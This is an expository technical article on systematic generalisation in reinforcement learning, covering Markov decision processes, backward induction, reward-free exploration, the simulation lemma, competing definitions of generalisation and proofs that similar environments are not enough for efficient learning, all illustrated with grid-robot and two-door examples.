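# Systematic generalisation in reinforcement learning: what a trained agent can plan in environments it has never seen

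## Environments, policies and planning: the concepts needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. Most agents train and then perform in a single environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a maze. Systematic generalisation is the stronger ability to do well across a whole family of environments, most of which the agent has never visited, and for goals that nobody specified during training. For example, after practising in a few buildings, the agent could plan a good route to any room in any similar building without exploring it first. Researchers ask when this is possible and how much experience it takes, and proving an answer requires exact definitions of "environment", "plan" and "similar".

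### One small environment

A simple example is a robot on a three-by-three grid of squares. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. A move into the outer wall also leaves it in place. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the top right square, which is the goal, and 0 for every other step.

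This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment. It has a set of states (the nine squares), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition model and usually a reward function. The transition model, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, and the return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed H.

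A policy is a rule for choosing actions. On a familiar floor, it only needs to depend on the current square and the number of steps left. When the floor's slipperiness is unknown, a policy that uses the whole history can do better, because past transitions help to identify the environment even when the agent sees its own state perfectly (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). The agent's sub-optimality is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

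Planning means computing a policy from the transition model and the reward function, without moving the robot at all. Backward induction does this exactly, starting from the end of the episode. Let V(k, s) be the best expected return from state s with k steps left. With no steps left it is 0. For every larger k,

V(k, s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(k − 1, s′) ],

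where the sum runs over all next states s′.

With one step left, the goal square is worth 1 and every other square 0. With two steps left, the goal is worth 2, since the robot can push against the wall and stay put, and a square next to it is worth 0.9. With three steps left, moving to the goal from that neighbouring square is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.89, pushing against a wall 0.9, and backing away 0.09. The planner records the best move and its value, then goes back one more step. For H = 10, the whole table takes 10 × 9 × 4 = 360 such evaluations. Comparing all the policies one by one would mean evaluating 4⁹⁰ of them, or about 10⁵⁴.

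### Learning a policy, or learning a model

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without the transition model. It can learn a policy directly, by trying actions and favouring those followed by high returns. Or it can use its experience to estimate the transition model and then plan with that estimate. Researchers call the estimate a world model.

If the goal moves to the bottom left square, the directly learned policy still drives the robot to the top right. The planning agent's world model is exactly as accurate as before, so the agent can compute a new policy with another 360 evaluations and no new experience. A new floor is harder to handle than a new goal. If the slip rate rises, or a wall appears between two squares, the world model is wrong as well, and the agent can use only what stays the same from one floor to the next.

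Context is the set of variables that distinguish one environment in a family from another, such as slip rate and wall layout. A task is one environment paired with one reward function. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2022) calls the whole environment family a "universe" and defines solving a task as producing a nearly optimal policy through planning alone.

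The contrast is somewhat less sharp in current systems. In Zhu's formulation, the policy takes the goal and the history as inputs, so one policy can serve many goals. Zhu also uses "world model" broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Backward induction needs a narrower kind of model, an approximation of P that returns probabilities for every state and action the planner has to consider.

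### How the agent gathers data

An agent can learn about an environment before it knows its goal. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits this process into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for some number of episodes and records states and actions, but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records without further contact with the environment.

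Jin and colleagues' algorithm sets its own rewards during exploration. For each state and each step of the episode, it rewards the agent only for being in that state at that step, and so learns policies that get there. It then collects data with a mixture of those policies, estimates P from the transition counts, and plans with the estimate. The same data can be used to plan for any number of reward functions. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a permitted sub-optimality of ε, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes.

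When the agent knows the reward function in advance, experience on the order of H²SA/ε² is enough. Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the experience needed by roughly S, the number of states. The lower-bound proof shows that this extra factor arises because an agent that must be ready for every reward function has to learn the full distribution over next states, while an agent with one known goal only has to learn which actions lead to better states.

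In the settings so far, the robot has to travel to a square before it can learn anything there. A generative model removes this requirement. It is a simulator in which the learner chooses any state and action and draws one next state, as if someone could put the robot down anywhere. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, call this assumption unrealistic in practice and count it among the strongest forms of access in the literature. They make it anyway because an impossibility result is stronger if the agent fails even with this much help. By contrast, Mutti and colleagues assume a generative model to show that an agent can succeed, which narrows the situations their theorem covers.

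### What a small error in the model costs

A world model estimated from finite data is never exact. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated value. The model's error is measured by the L1 distance between the true and estimated probability distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. If the true slip rate is 0.105 and the agent believes it is 0.1, the probabilities of moving and staying are each off by 0.005, so the L1 distance is 0.01.

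Let P be the true transition model and M the learned one. Both have the same states, actions, horizon and rewards, and every reward is between 0 and 1. Suppose their next-state distributions differ by at most λ in L1 distance at every state and action. The derivation below follows the finite-horizon version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

Fix any policy. Let U(k, s) be its expected return under P with k steps left, and W(k, s) its expected return under M. The immediate reward is the same under both and cancels. Writing P(s′) and M(s′) for the next-state probabilities under the policy's choice of action,

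U(k, s) − W(k, s) = Σ P(s′) · U(k − 1, s′) − Σ M(s′) · W(k − 1, s′).

Adding and subtracting Σ M(s′) · U(k − 1, s′) splits the right-hand side in two:

Σ [P(s′) − M(s′)] · U(k − 1, s′) + Σ M(s′) · [U(k − 1, s′) − W(k − 1, s′)].

The first sum is the cost of mispredicting the very next state. U(k − 1, s′) lies between 0 and k − 1, since only k − 1 rewards remain. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting the midpoint (k − 1)/2 from every U changes nothing, and it leaves numbers of size at most (k − 1)/2. The first sum is therefore at most λ(k − 1)/2. The second sum is an average of the errors with one step fewer to go, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If e(k) is the largest error with k steps left, then

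e(k) ≤ λ(k − 1)/2 + e(k − 1), with e(0) = 0.

Adding these up from k = 1 to k = H gives e(H) ≤ λH(H − 1)/4.

That covers one policy under two models. The agent, however, runs the policy that is best under M, and the question is how far it falls short of the policy that is best under P. Start with the truly best policy and evaluate it under M instead of P: its value drops by at most e(H). Switch, still under M, to the agent's policy: nothing is lost, because that policy is the best one there. Then evaluate the agent's policy under P again, which costs at most another e(H). The total loss is at most 2e(H), or

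λH(H − 1)/2.

Jin and colleagues use the same split, with an extra term for a planner that finds only an approximately optimal policy under M.

For λ = 0.01 and H = 10, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10. For H = 100, it is 49.5 out of a possible 100. Making the episode ten times longer multiplies the bound by 110, because there are more steps at which the agent can go wrong and more reward left to lose after each one. From H = 201 onwards, the bound is at least H, the maximum possible loss, so it is uninformative.

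Part of this bound reflects real error, and part comes from a loose proof. The recursion lets the model misplace a further λ/2 of probability at every step, so over a long enough episode the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which shrinks by at most a fraction λ/2 at each step. For one policy at H = 100, their bound is about 21.2, compared with 24.75 for the classic one. They also show that their bound cannot be improved, using an example that is easy to adapt to the robot. Suppose the robot sits on a square that gives a reward of 1 per step. Under one model it stays there forever, and under the other it has a 0.005 chance at each step of falling into a pit that gives no reward and has no exit. Over 100 steps, the expected returns are 100 and about 78.8. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator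 Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from how the model is trained, since sharper analysis has little left to offer.

The lemma describes the worst case, and the actual loss can be smaller. On the nine-square floor, a plan made for a slip rate of 0.1 loses nothing at 0.105, because heading straight for the goal is best at both rates. The lemma also requires the models to agree at every state and action, which an exploring agent usually can't achieve because some states are almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues address this by showing that states which no policy reaches with appreciable probability add very little to the error in value. Finally, the lemma takes the model as given and does not bound the experience needed to learn one.

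Comparing the powers of H in bounds from different papers means little unless the rewards are on the same scale, which they are not always. Malik and colleagues assume that the total return never exceeds 1. U then lies between 0 and 1 however many steps remain, each misprediction changes the expected return by at most λ/2, and the same derivation gives a loss of at most λ(H − 1). This bound has one fewer power of H, but at λ = 0.01 and H = 100 it is still 0.99, when the largest possible loss is 1. Other papers let episodes run forever and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H as the horizon.

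### Where the word "systematic" comes from

The term comes from a dispute about the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone learning English by memorising an enormous phrase book. Because any part of the book can be learned without the rest, that person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers who understand "John loves the girl" always understand "the girl loves John" too. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts, and they argued that neural networks offered no reason to expect it.

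Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with SCAN, a data set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", each paired with the correct sequence of actions. Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best recurrent network got 99.8% of the rest right. But when the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with all the combined commands for verbs such as "walk" and "run", the best network got only 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right. On action sequences longer than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

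Later systems have surpassed those networks. By 2023, the same two researchers had brought errors below 1% on SCAN's tests of new words and word combinations by training a network on many small artificial languages (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*). A system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reached 99.59% accuracy on the full benchmark, though ordinary transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new sentence templates.

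Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-examined the 2023 method and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training distribution. They also argue that test scores could not settle the original question. A lookup table holding all four sentences of a four-sentence language would score perfectly, but nothing about the table explains why it has all four rather than three.

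Work on reinforcement learning mostly considers only behaviour, meaning whether the agent succeeds on every task in the family. An agent that stores a separate policy for each floor it has practised on is still closely analogous to the phrase book. It can master any number of floors but has no basis for choosing actions on a new one.

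## What it means to generalise systematically, and why it is hard to define

An agent that stores a separate policy for each floor does not generalise, but it is harder to say what an agent must achieve to count as generalising. Researchers use at least five definitions of success, and the same agent can meet one perfectly and fail another completely.

### A notation for families of environments

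Most of the definitions fit the contextual Markov decision process, the notation that *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses for the whole field. It adds a context c to the state, which stays fixed for an episode and determines the transition model, the rewards, the starting state and what the agent observes. A distribution p(c) gives the probability of each context. The researcher picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing. In Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the seed from which the program builds a level. The standard protocol is to train on 200 seeds and measure the average return over all seeds.

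If the agent sees the context, the whole family amounts to one large Markov decision process with the context as part of the state. If it doesn't, the problem is partially observable, meaning that what happens next depends on something hidden from the agent. Kirk and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on everything the agent has seen so far in its single test episode. Mutti and colleagues use policies that depend only on the current state and step, so the agent can't learn from earlier transitions.

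### Two doors with nothing to tell them apart

A small example shows how three of the definitions differ. A robot starts each episode in a hall with two doors. One leads to the goal room, where the robot earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to a closet, where it earns nothing. The episode then ends. The goal room is behind the left door in one of the family's two environments and behind the right door in the other. Nothing in the hall shows which environment the robot is in. The robot knows the reward function and lacks only the transition model. The best policy earns 1 in either environment.

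Mutti and colleagues set the strictest standard. For every environment in the family and every reward function, the agent must produce a policy with a sub-optimality of at most ε, however small ε is, without interacting with that environment. Suppose the robot goes left with probability q. Its sub-optimality is 1 − q when the goal is on the left and q when it is on the right. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and no policy meets the standard for any ε below 1/2. More training would not help, because the robot could know both environments perfectly and still not know which one it was in.

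A requirement on average return is much easier to meet. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that training and test environments come from the same probability distribution. It calls a policy ε-optimal "in expectation" if its average return is within ε of the best that any single policy can achieve. If the goal is equally likely to be at either door, the average return is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q, so every policy is optimal. If the goal is on the left 90% of the time, always going left earns the best possible average, 0.9, even though the robot never reaches the goal when it is on the right.

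Ye and colleagues also define a stricter average, optimality "in instance", which compares a policy with the best policy for each separate environment. That best policy in effect knows where the goal is. With two equally likely doors, every policy falls short of the best policy for each environment by 1/2 on average. The difference between the two averages is the performance lost by having to use one policy for different environments. They prove that for some families of environments, no policy gets close to optimal in instance without interacting with the test environment.

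A small average shortfall still allows serious failures in individual environments. No shortfall is negative, so if the average is ε, the robot can fall short by as much as ε/p in an environment with probability p. With ε = 0.01, it can fail outright in an environment that makes up 1% of the distribution.

The result changes if the agent can practise in the test environment. Ye and colleagues let the agent play K episodes in one unknown, unchanging environment and define its regret as the sum of its shortfalls over all of them. A robot with memory tries the left door first, keeps going left if it finds the goal, and otherwise goes right from then on. It fails at most once, so over 100 episodes it loses at most 0.01 per episode on average. This works because a mistake affects only one episode and the robot can start again. If the wrong door led to a stairwell that wrecked the robot, it would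 have no second attempt.

### New combinations of familiar things

A sign in the hall makes the problem solvable without practice, and also allows a different kind of test. Suppose the sign is an arrow that points towards the goal if it is red and away from it if it is blue. The robot trains with red arrows pointing in both directions, but with blue arrows pointing only left. It is then tested with a blue arrow pointing right. Under the fourth definition, an agent generalises systematically if it acts or predicts correctly when every factor (here, colour and direction) is familiar and only the combination is new.

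In the fourth case, a robot that has learned "blue means the opposite" goes left and finds the goal. But another rule fits the three training cases equally well: go left for a red arrow pointing left, and right for anything else. A robot that has learned this rule goes right in the fourth case and misses the goal. Since both rules fit the training data, a preference for one has to come from the learning method or from an assumption about how colour and direction combine.

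Kirk and colleagues call this kind of test combinatorial interpolation and treat it as a test of systematicity. In their example, an agent trains with either friction or gravity varying between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Testing it with both at 0.5 combines values it has seen only separately. Testing it with friction at 0.2 requires extrapolation, which is harder. Researchers can run such tests only if they can control each factor separately. Procgen doesn't allow this, because a single seed determines everything about a level.

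*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) applies the same idea to world models and counts the action as one of the factors. C is the set of state-action combinations that occur in training, and C× is the set of all possible combinations of the individual values seen there. All test combinations must lie inside C×, at least one must lie outside C, and the transition model must stay the same. The definition therefore applies to situations within an environment, whereas the earlier ones apply to environments.

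Including the action exposes a failure that training accuracy can hide. Suppose all the training records come from an expert who reads the sign and always takes the correct door. A model that predicts "the robot will enter the goal room" whatever the action then has no training error, but a planner cannot use it to choose between the doors. Nam and colleagues point out that data from goal-directed behaviour encourages such shortcuts, and the current world models they tested consistently failed on recombined states and actions.

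### Problems of any size

The fifth definition comes from classical planning, a field of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions in environments with fully known, deterministic rules. A planning domain specifies the kinds of relations and actions that are possible. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, one block can be on another, and the agent can stack and unstack blocks. An instance of Blocksworld specifies the particular blocks, their starting arrangement and the goal. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) describe the aim as a general policy that solves any solvable instance of the domain, with any number of objects.

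They distinguish generalisation to new states, to new states and goals, and to new states, goals and problem sizes. Mutti and colleagues cover new states and goals but not new sizes, because all the environments in their family share one set of states. A three-by-three floor and a thirty-by-thirty floor could not both belong to the same family. The planning definition is easier to meet in other respects. The agent receives a complete description of each instance, including the results of every action, so it never faces the two-door problem. It also only has to reach the goal, by a route of any length.

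The difficulty comes from a limit on computation. A general policy must choose actions without searching through possible futures, whereas Mutti and colleagues let the agent plan without a time limit. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, everything is visible and a search with unlimited time would find a solution whenever one exists. But Aichmüller and colleagues state that intractable domains such as Sokoban have no perfect general policy. For those domains, they instead aim to learn an estimate of the distance to the goal, which speeds up the search.

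### How a lack of knowledge hides part of the environment

The two-door robot fails because the hall contains no sign. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training has the same effect even when the sign is there. Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo. The robot learns to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to follow the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it should peek instead.

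The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the zoo is fully observed in the usual sense. The otters' location is hidden only because the robot has not learned to read maps well enough. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process). They begin with a prior distribution over possible environments and update it with the training data. Each episode takes place in one environment drawn from the updated distribution. The agent sees its state as usual, but not which environment it is in.

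If the prior is correct, a policy's return in this constructed problem equals its expected return at test time. This follows from the definitions, since both average the policy's return over the same distribution of environments. Results about partially observable problems therefore apply to generalisation. In general, the best policy needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random.

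A second version of the two-door example shows why. Suppose that a wrong door loses the robot one point and returns it to the hall, that the correct door ends the episode, and that the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the goal being behind the left door. With memory, it tries left and then, if necessary, right, and makes 0.2 mistakes on average. Without memory or a step counter, it cannot tell its second visit to the hall from its first. If it always goes left, it never reaches a goal on the right. With a limit of 20 attempts, it then makes 0.2 × 20 = 4 mistakes on average.

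Choosing at random is better. If the robot picks the correct door with probability π on each attempt, it makes 1/π − 1 mistakes on average before it succeeds. With no limit on attempts, its expected number of mistakes is

0.8/π(left) + 0.2/π(right) − 1.

This is smallest when the two probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which makes them 2/3 and 1/3. The robot then makes 0.8 mistakes on average. It averages 1 mistake if it chooses with a fair coin, and also if it chooses the doors with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

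Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of this game with ten possible answers. The agent trained on 10,000 pictures of clothing and had up to 20 guesses to name the type of garment in each. A standard algorithm, deep Q-learning, produced a policy that repeated its first guess even after feedback that the guess was wrong. Two other agents, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination, did as well as this policy in training and better on new pictures.

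The best action under uncertainty can even be one that is optimal in none of the possible environments. In another of their constructions, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another earns −2 and 1, and staying put always earns 0. Each risky action averages −0.5, so the agent should stay put. A planner that picks one environment and computes the best policy for it will never stay put, however accurate its model of that environment.

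The argument applies only to average return, and it assumes a correct prior, which is rarely available for complicated environments. The best achievable policy also may not be a good one. With one attempt at two equally likely doors, for example, no policy can average a return above 1/2. In their 2021 experiments, Ghosh and colleagues had to approximate the distribution over environments with four policies, each trained on a different random resample of the levels and penalised for disagreeing with the combined policy. Their method beat a standard algorithm on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the other.

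### Why every limit on the family decides part of the answer

Two environments are enough to make the strictest definition unattainable, so any positive result must restrict the family of environments. Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certain that the contextual notation alone gives no guarantee on learning, because someone can always construct a family whose training contexts reveal nothing about the test contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) likewise calls the problem impossible without enough structure and prior information. But a restriction strong enough to make success possible also largely determines what counts as success.

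Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should contain only tasks for which a single policy is optimal in both training and testing. The two doors break this rule without a sign but satisfy it once the arrow is added. The rule ensures that a good policy exists, but not that an agent can find it. The zoos satisfy the rule, since a policy that reads every map correctly is best in all of them, but the zookeeper still cannot learn that policy from a handful of zoos.

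Another option is to require the environments to have similar transition models. Mutti and colleagues assume, among other things, that one shared model is within an L1 distance λ of every environment in the family. In the two-door example, going left always leads to the goal room in one environment and to the closet in the other. The L1 distance between those two distributions is 2, so any shared model is at least 1 away from one of them. Mutti and colleagues describe λ = 1 as meaning no shared structure. Their assumption thus rules out the two-door problem from the start, and their guarantee still includes an error that they call unavoidable.

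A restriction can also be so tight that success means very little. If the nine-square floors differ only in slip rate, between 0.1 and 0.105, an agent that memorised its policy on one floor would be optimal for that goal across an infinite family. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on how much variety its assumptions allow. This can be hard to judge in experimental work because, as Kirk and colleagues note, researchers often do not state the assumptions behind their benchmarks and methods.

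### What a definition should fix

To compare two results, a reader needs to know the environment family, the reward functions, what the agent learns about the test environment beforehand, and whether the standard applies to the worst case or the average. The five definitions make different choices:

| Definition | Family | Rewards or goals | Information about the test environment | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
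| Every task | All environments with the same states and actions that satisfy the assumptions | Every reward function | The reward function | Near-optimal in the worst case |
| Average | A distribution of environments | Those that come with each environment | None in advance | Near-optimal on average |
| After practice | A distribution of environments | Those that come with each environment | Whatever K scored episodes reveal | Small total regret, on average |
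| New combinations | New combinations of familiar states and actions | New goals | The current observation | Accurate predictions and successful plans |
| Any size | All solvable instances of a planning domain | The goal of each instance | A complete description | Reaches the goal in every instance, without search |

The difficulty of a family of environments can depend on the reward. If the two-door robot were rewarded for leaving the hall by either door, every policy would be optimal. Differences between environments can matter for one goal but not another, so an agent's success with one reward function is weak evidence about how it would do with other reward functions.

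The term "zero-shot" often causes confusion because researchers use it for agents that receive different information at test time. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for agents that must cope with a change within their first episode in the new environment. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) gives the agent the new environment's true parameters in its zero-shot tests, and classes tests as few-shot if the agent has to estimate those parameters from a few interactions. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) give the agent a short record of someone else's exploration of the test environment, without rewards, and still call the result zero-shot. In the two-door problem, a record of one trip through either door would be enough to find the solution. Their target is otherwise close to the strictest definition,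 because it covers the worst case over unseen environments and reward functions.

Such a record helps only if the agent uses it to tell the environments apart. Bobrin and colleagues trained an existing method on grids with different layouts of walls and doors, without indicating which layout it was in. The method averaged over the possible futures, and its policy was poor on every layout, including those in the training data. They then added a network that infers the layout from the record.

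"Worst case" also needs a definition. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) describes robust reinforcement learning as the search for the best policy in the worst environment. Suppose the family gains a third environment, in which both doors lead to closets. Every policy then has a worst return of 0, so this standard can't distinguish between policies. Regret avoids this problem because even the best policy earns 0 in the third environment, so every policy has zero regret there.

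A policy can minimise worst-case regret and still fail in mazes it could have solved. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a pair of mazes much like the two doors. The two mazes look identical but have the goal at opposite ends, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and −1 for going the wrong way. The best it can do is toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 1 in each. The same family contains ordinary solvable mazes where reaching the goal earns 0.9, so regret there cannot exceed 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin in the first pair and never solves an ordinary maze therefore achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues propose settling the agent's behaviour in the worst mazes first, then minimising the largest regret among the others, and repeating this until no mazes are left.

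Claims about worst-case performance also need different evidence from claims about average performance. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes current practice as running agents in a large number of unseen environments and counting the successes. If those environments are a random sample, the count estimates average performance. It is much weaker evidence about the worst case. If an agent fails in 1% of environments, a random sample of 100 will include no failures about 37% of the time. No finite number of tests can cover an infinite family of environments, so a claim about every environment in such a family requires a proof.

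## Proofs that similar environments are not enough

Requiring environments to be similar is the obvious way to restrict a family of them, but it does not guarantee that an agent can efficiently find a policy that works in all of them. Proofs from 2021 onwards show that the search can be intractable even when such a policy exists and the environments have nearly the same transitions and rewards.

### Opposed optimal actions

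The two-door problem extends to any number of doors. Ye and colleagues consider M environments with one state, M actions and one step per episode. Environment i pays 1 for action i and nothing for any other action. Suppose the agent meets environment i with probability p(i), and its policy chooses action i with probability q(i). Its average return is

p(1)·q(1) + p(2)·q(2) + … + p(M)·q(M).

Since the q(i) add up to 1, this cannot exceed the largest p(i). The best policy for each separate environment earns 1, so every policy falls short of that by at least 1 minus the largest p(i) on average. With ten equally likely environments the shortfall is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as M grows. More training cannot reduce the shortfall, as with two doors.

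*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same impossibility holds for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and never acts during training.

This proof relies on environments whose best actions conflict, and few people would call such environments similar. A natural response is to require that one policy be optimal in every environment considered.

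### A shared solution that is too expensive to find

Malik and colleagues call their version of this requirement Weak Proximity. All environments in the family have the same states and actions. For every state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most ξ(r), and the next-state distributions differ by at most ξ(tr) in total variation, which is half the L1 distance. A single policy also comes within α of the best possible return in every environment, starting from the usual start state.

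They also assume that each environment is easy to solve alone. The agent has an algorithm that finds an optimal policy for any one environment, from any state, with on the order of |A|·H^k queries to the generative model, where |A| is the number of actions and k is a constant of at least 3. Each environment also has an optimal linear policy, which scores every action by a weighted sum of d numbers describing the state and action.

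Their Theorem 1 shows that all this can still be insufficient. It proves that there is a family of environments with identical deterministic transitions, rewards that differ by an amount of order 1/H, and a shared policy that is exactly optimal, where any algorithm needs on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries to find a good policy with probability at least 1/2. Here, a good policy is one whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's, when no return can exceed 1. The bound holds even if the algorithm has access to a generative model.

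The proof uses a tree, like a building in which a robot goes left or right at each of 100 steps and never returns to a fork. The forks in the first half of the route lead to 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) separate wings. In every environment, each wing contains exactly one fully rewarded route. Rewards start about 21 forks into the wing, and a robot on that route then earns about 0.034 per step, for a total of 1.

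Within each environment, the rewarded route is in the same position in every wing but one, and that position changes between environments. In the remaining wing, the route leads to the same room in every environment. The policy that goes to that room is the shared solution.

The robot can easily solve any single environment. It picks a wing, checks the roughly 2 million states where a reward could first appear, finds the one with the reward, and follows the rewards from there. But in an ordinary wing, the resulting route works in that environment and almost none of the others. To find the shared route, the robot has to find the exceptional wing. The ordinary wings all follow the same pattern, and querying one doesn't help locate the exceptional wing. The features don't help either, because Malik and colleagues draw them at random, independently of the rewards.

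The written proof supports a smaller exponent than the theorem states. For H = 100 and two actions, |A|^H is about 10³⁰, but there are only 2^(H/2 − 1) wings. Once the robot has solved one environment in one wing, it can check the corresponding room in each of the others until it finds the mismatch. This takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ queries, against about 2 million for a single environment, with constants omitted in both cases. For H = 40, the stated formula gives about 10¹² queries, but there are only about 520,000 wings, and solving one environment already takes about 128,000 queries. The number of queries still grows exponentially with H, but it far exceeds the number for a single environment only when episodes are long.

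A corollary covers agents that may practise in the test environment. Such an agent can solve a new environment from this family substantially faster than from scratch only if it has already used an exponential number of queries in training. The agent can still solve the new environment in about 2 million queries, but training with a feasible number of queries does not make it substantially faster.

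### Why the threshold is about 1/H

The simulation lemma shows that differences between environments well below the threshold of 1/H cause little loss. If returns are at most 1, one policy's returns in two environments differ by at most H·(ξ(r) + ξ(tr)). For example, if the transitions are identical, H = 100 and rewards differ by at most 0.0005 at every step, the returns differ by at most 0.05. An agent can then use the optimal policy for one environment in the other and lose at most 0.1 in return.

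In the tree, the rewards differ by 0.034 per step, and 100 × 0.034 is 3.4, so the lemma is uninformative. Each difference is small, but 29 of them lie along the same route, so that route earns 1 in one environment and can earn 0 in another.

Malik and colleagues also prove a version in which the environments have identical rewards but different transitions. The forks take up the first half of the episode and lead to corridors 50 steps long, each with a reward at the far end. In a good corridor the robot always advances. In a bad one it has a probability of 10/H, here 0.1, of dropping out at each step, so it reaches the end with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. One corridor is good in every environment, while the other good corridors vary between environments. The wings begin a quarter of the way through the episode, so the same counting argument gives an exponent of about H/4.

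The second version matters more for an agent that plans. In the first, the transitions are the same everywhere, so an agent that learned the test environment's reward function could compute a rewarded route without any queries. That version is hard only because the agent must commit to a policy without knowing which rewards apply. In the second version, the agent can know the reward function and still be unable to plan, because it doesn't know which corridors are good.

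*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) shows how much knowing the reward can help. It considers tasks with the same transitions and different known rewards. A planner that explores for K episodes and estimates the transition model achieves a sub-optimality of order 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. Any agent that instead imitates expert actions has an average sub-optimality of at least order min(H, H·S·C/K) on some set of tasks, where S is the number of states and C the number of tasks. The planner can use each transition it observes for every task, while an expert's action shows what to do in only one.

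Zhang and colleagues estimate that planning has the advantage only when C, the number of tasks, is at least of order H⁴·S·A/ε, where A is the number of actions. For the nine-square floor with H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 3.6 million tasks, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears if the planner has to estimate each task's reward separately. The planner's requirements also grow with the number of states, so the result does not make planning practical in a building with 10³⁰ rooms.

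### A shared policy from every state

In the tree, the shared policy is good only if the robot follows it from the entrance. After one wrong turn into an ordinary wing, the robot faces the many-door problem again, with a different best route in each environment. Strong Proximity rules this out by requiring one policy that comes within α of the best return in every environment from every state, including states the policy would never visit.

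Malik and colleagues prove that this is sufficient when the transitions are deterministic and identical across the family. Their algorithm builds a plan one action at a time:

1. Sample n environments from the family.
2. In each one, replay the actions chosen so far. Because the transitions are the same, this always leads to the same state.
3. Try each available action, and add its reward to an estimate of the best return achievable from the next state.
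4. Average these totals over the sampled environments, add the action with the highest average to the plan, and repeat for the next step.

The algorithm's behaviour on the tree shows why Weak Proximity is too weak. Every wing contains a route worth 1 in every environment, so at each early fork, going left and going right both have an average value of exactly 1. The algorithm therefore picks a wing arbitrarily and almost certainly gets the wrong one. Each estimate assumes that the robot will later follow the best route for its particular environment, which it cannot do without knowing which environment it is in. Under Strong Proximity, a single policy comes close to all those estimates, so the algorithm can rely on the averages.

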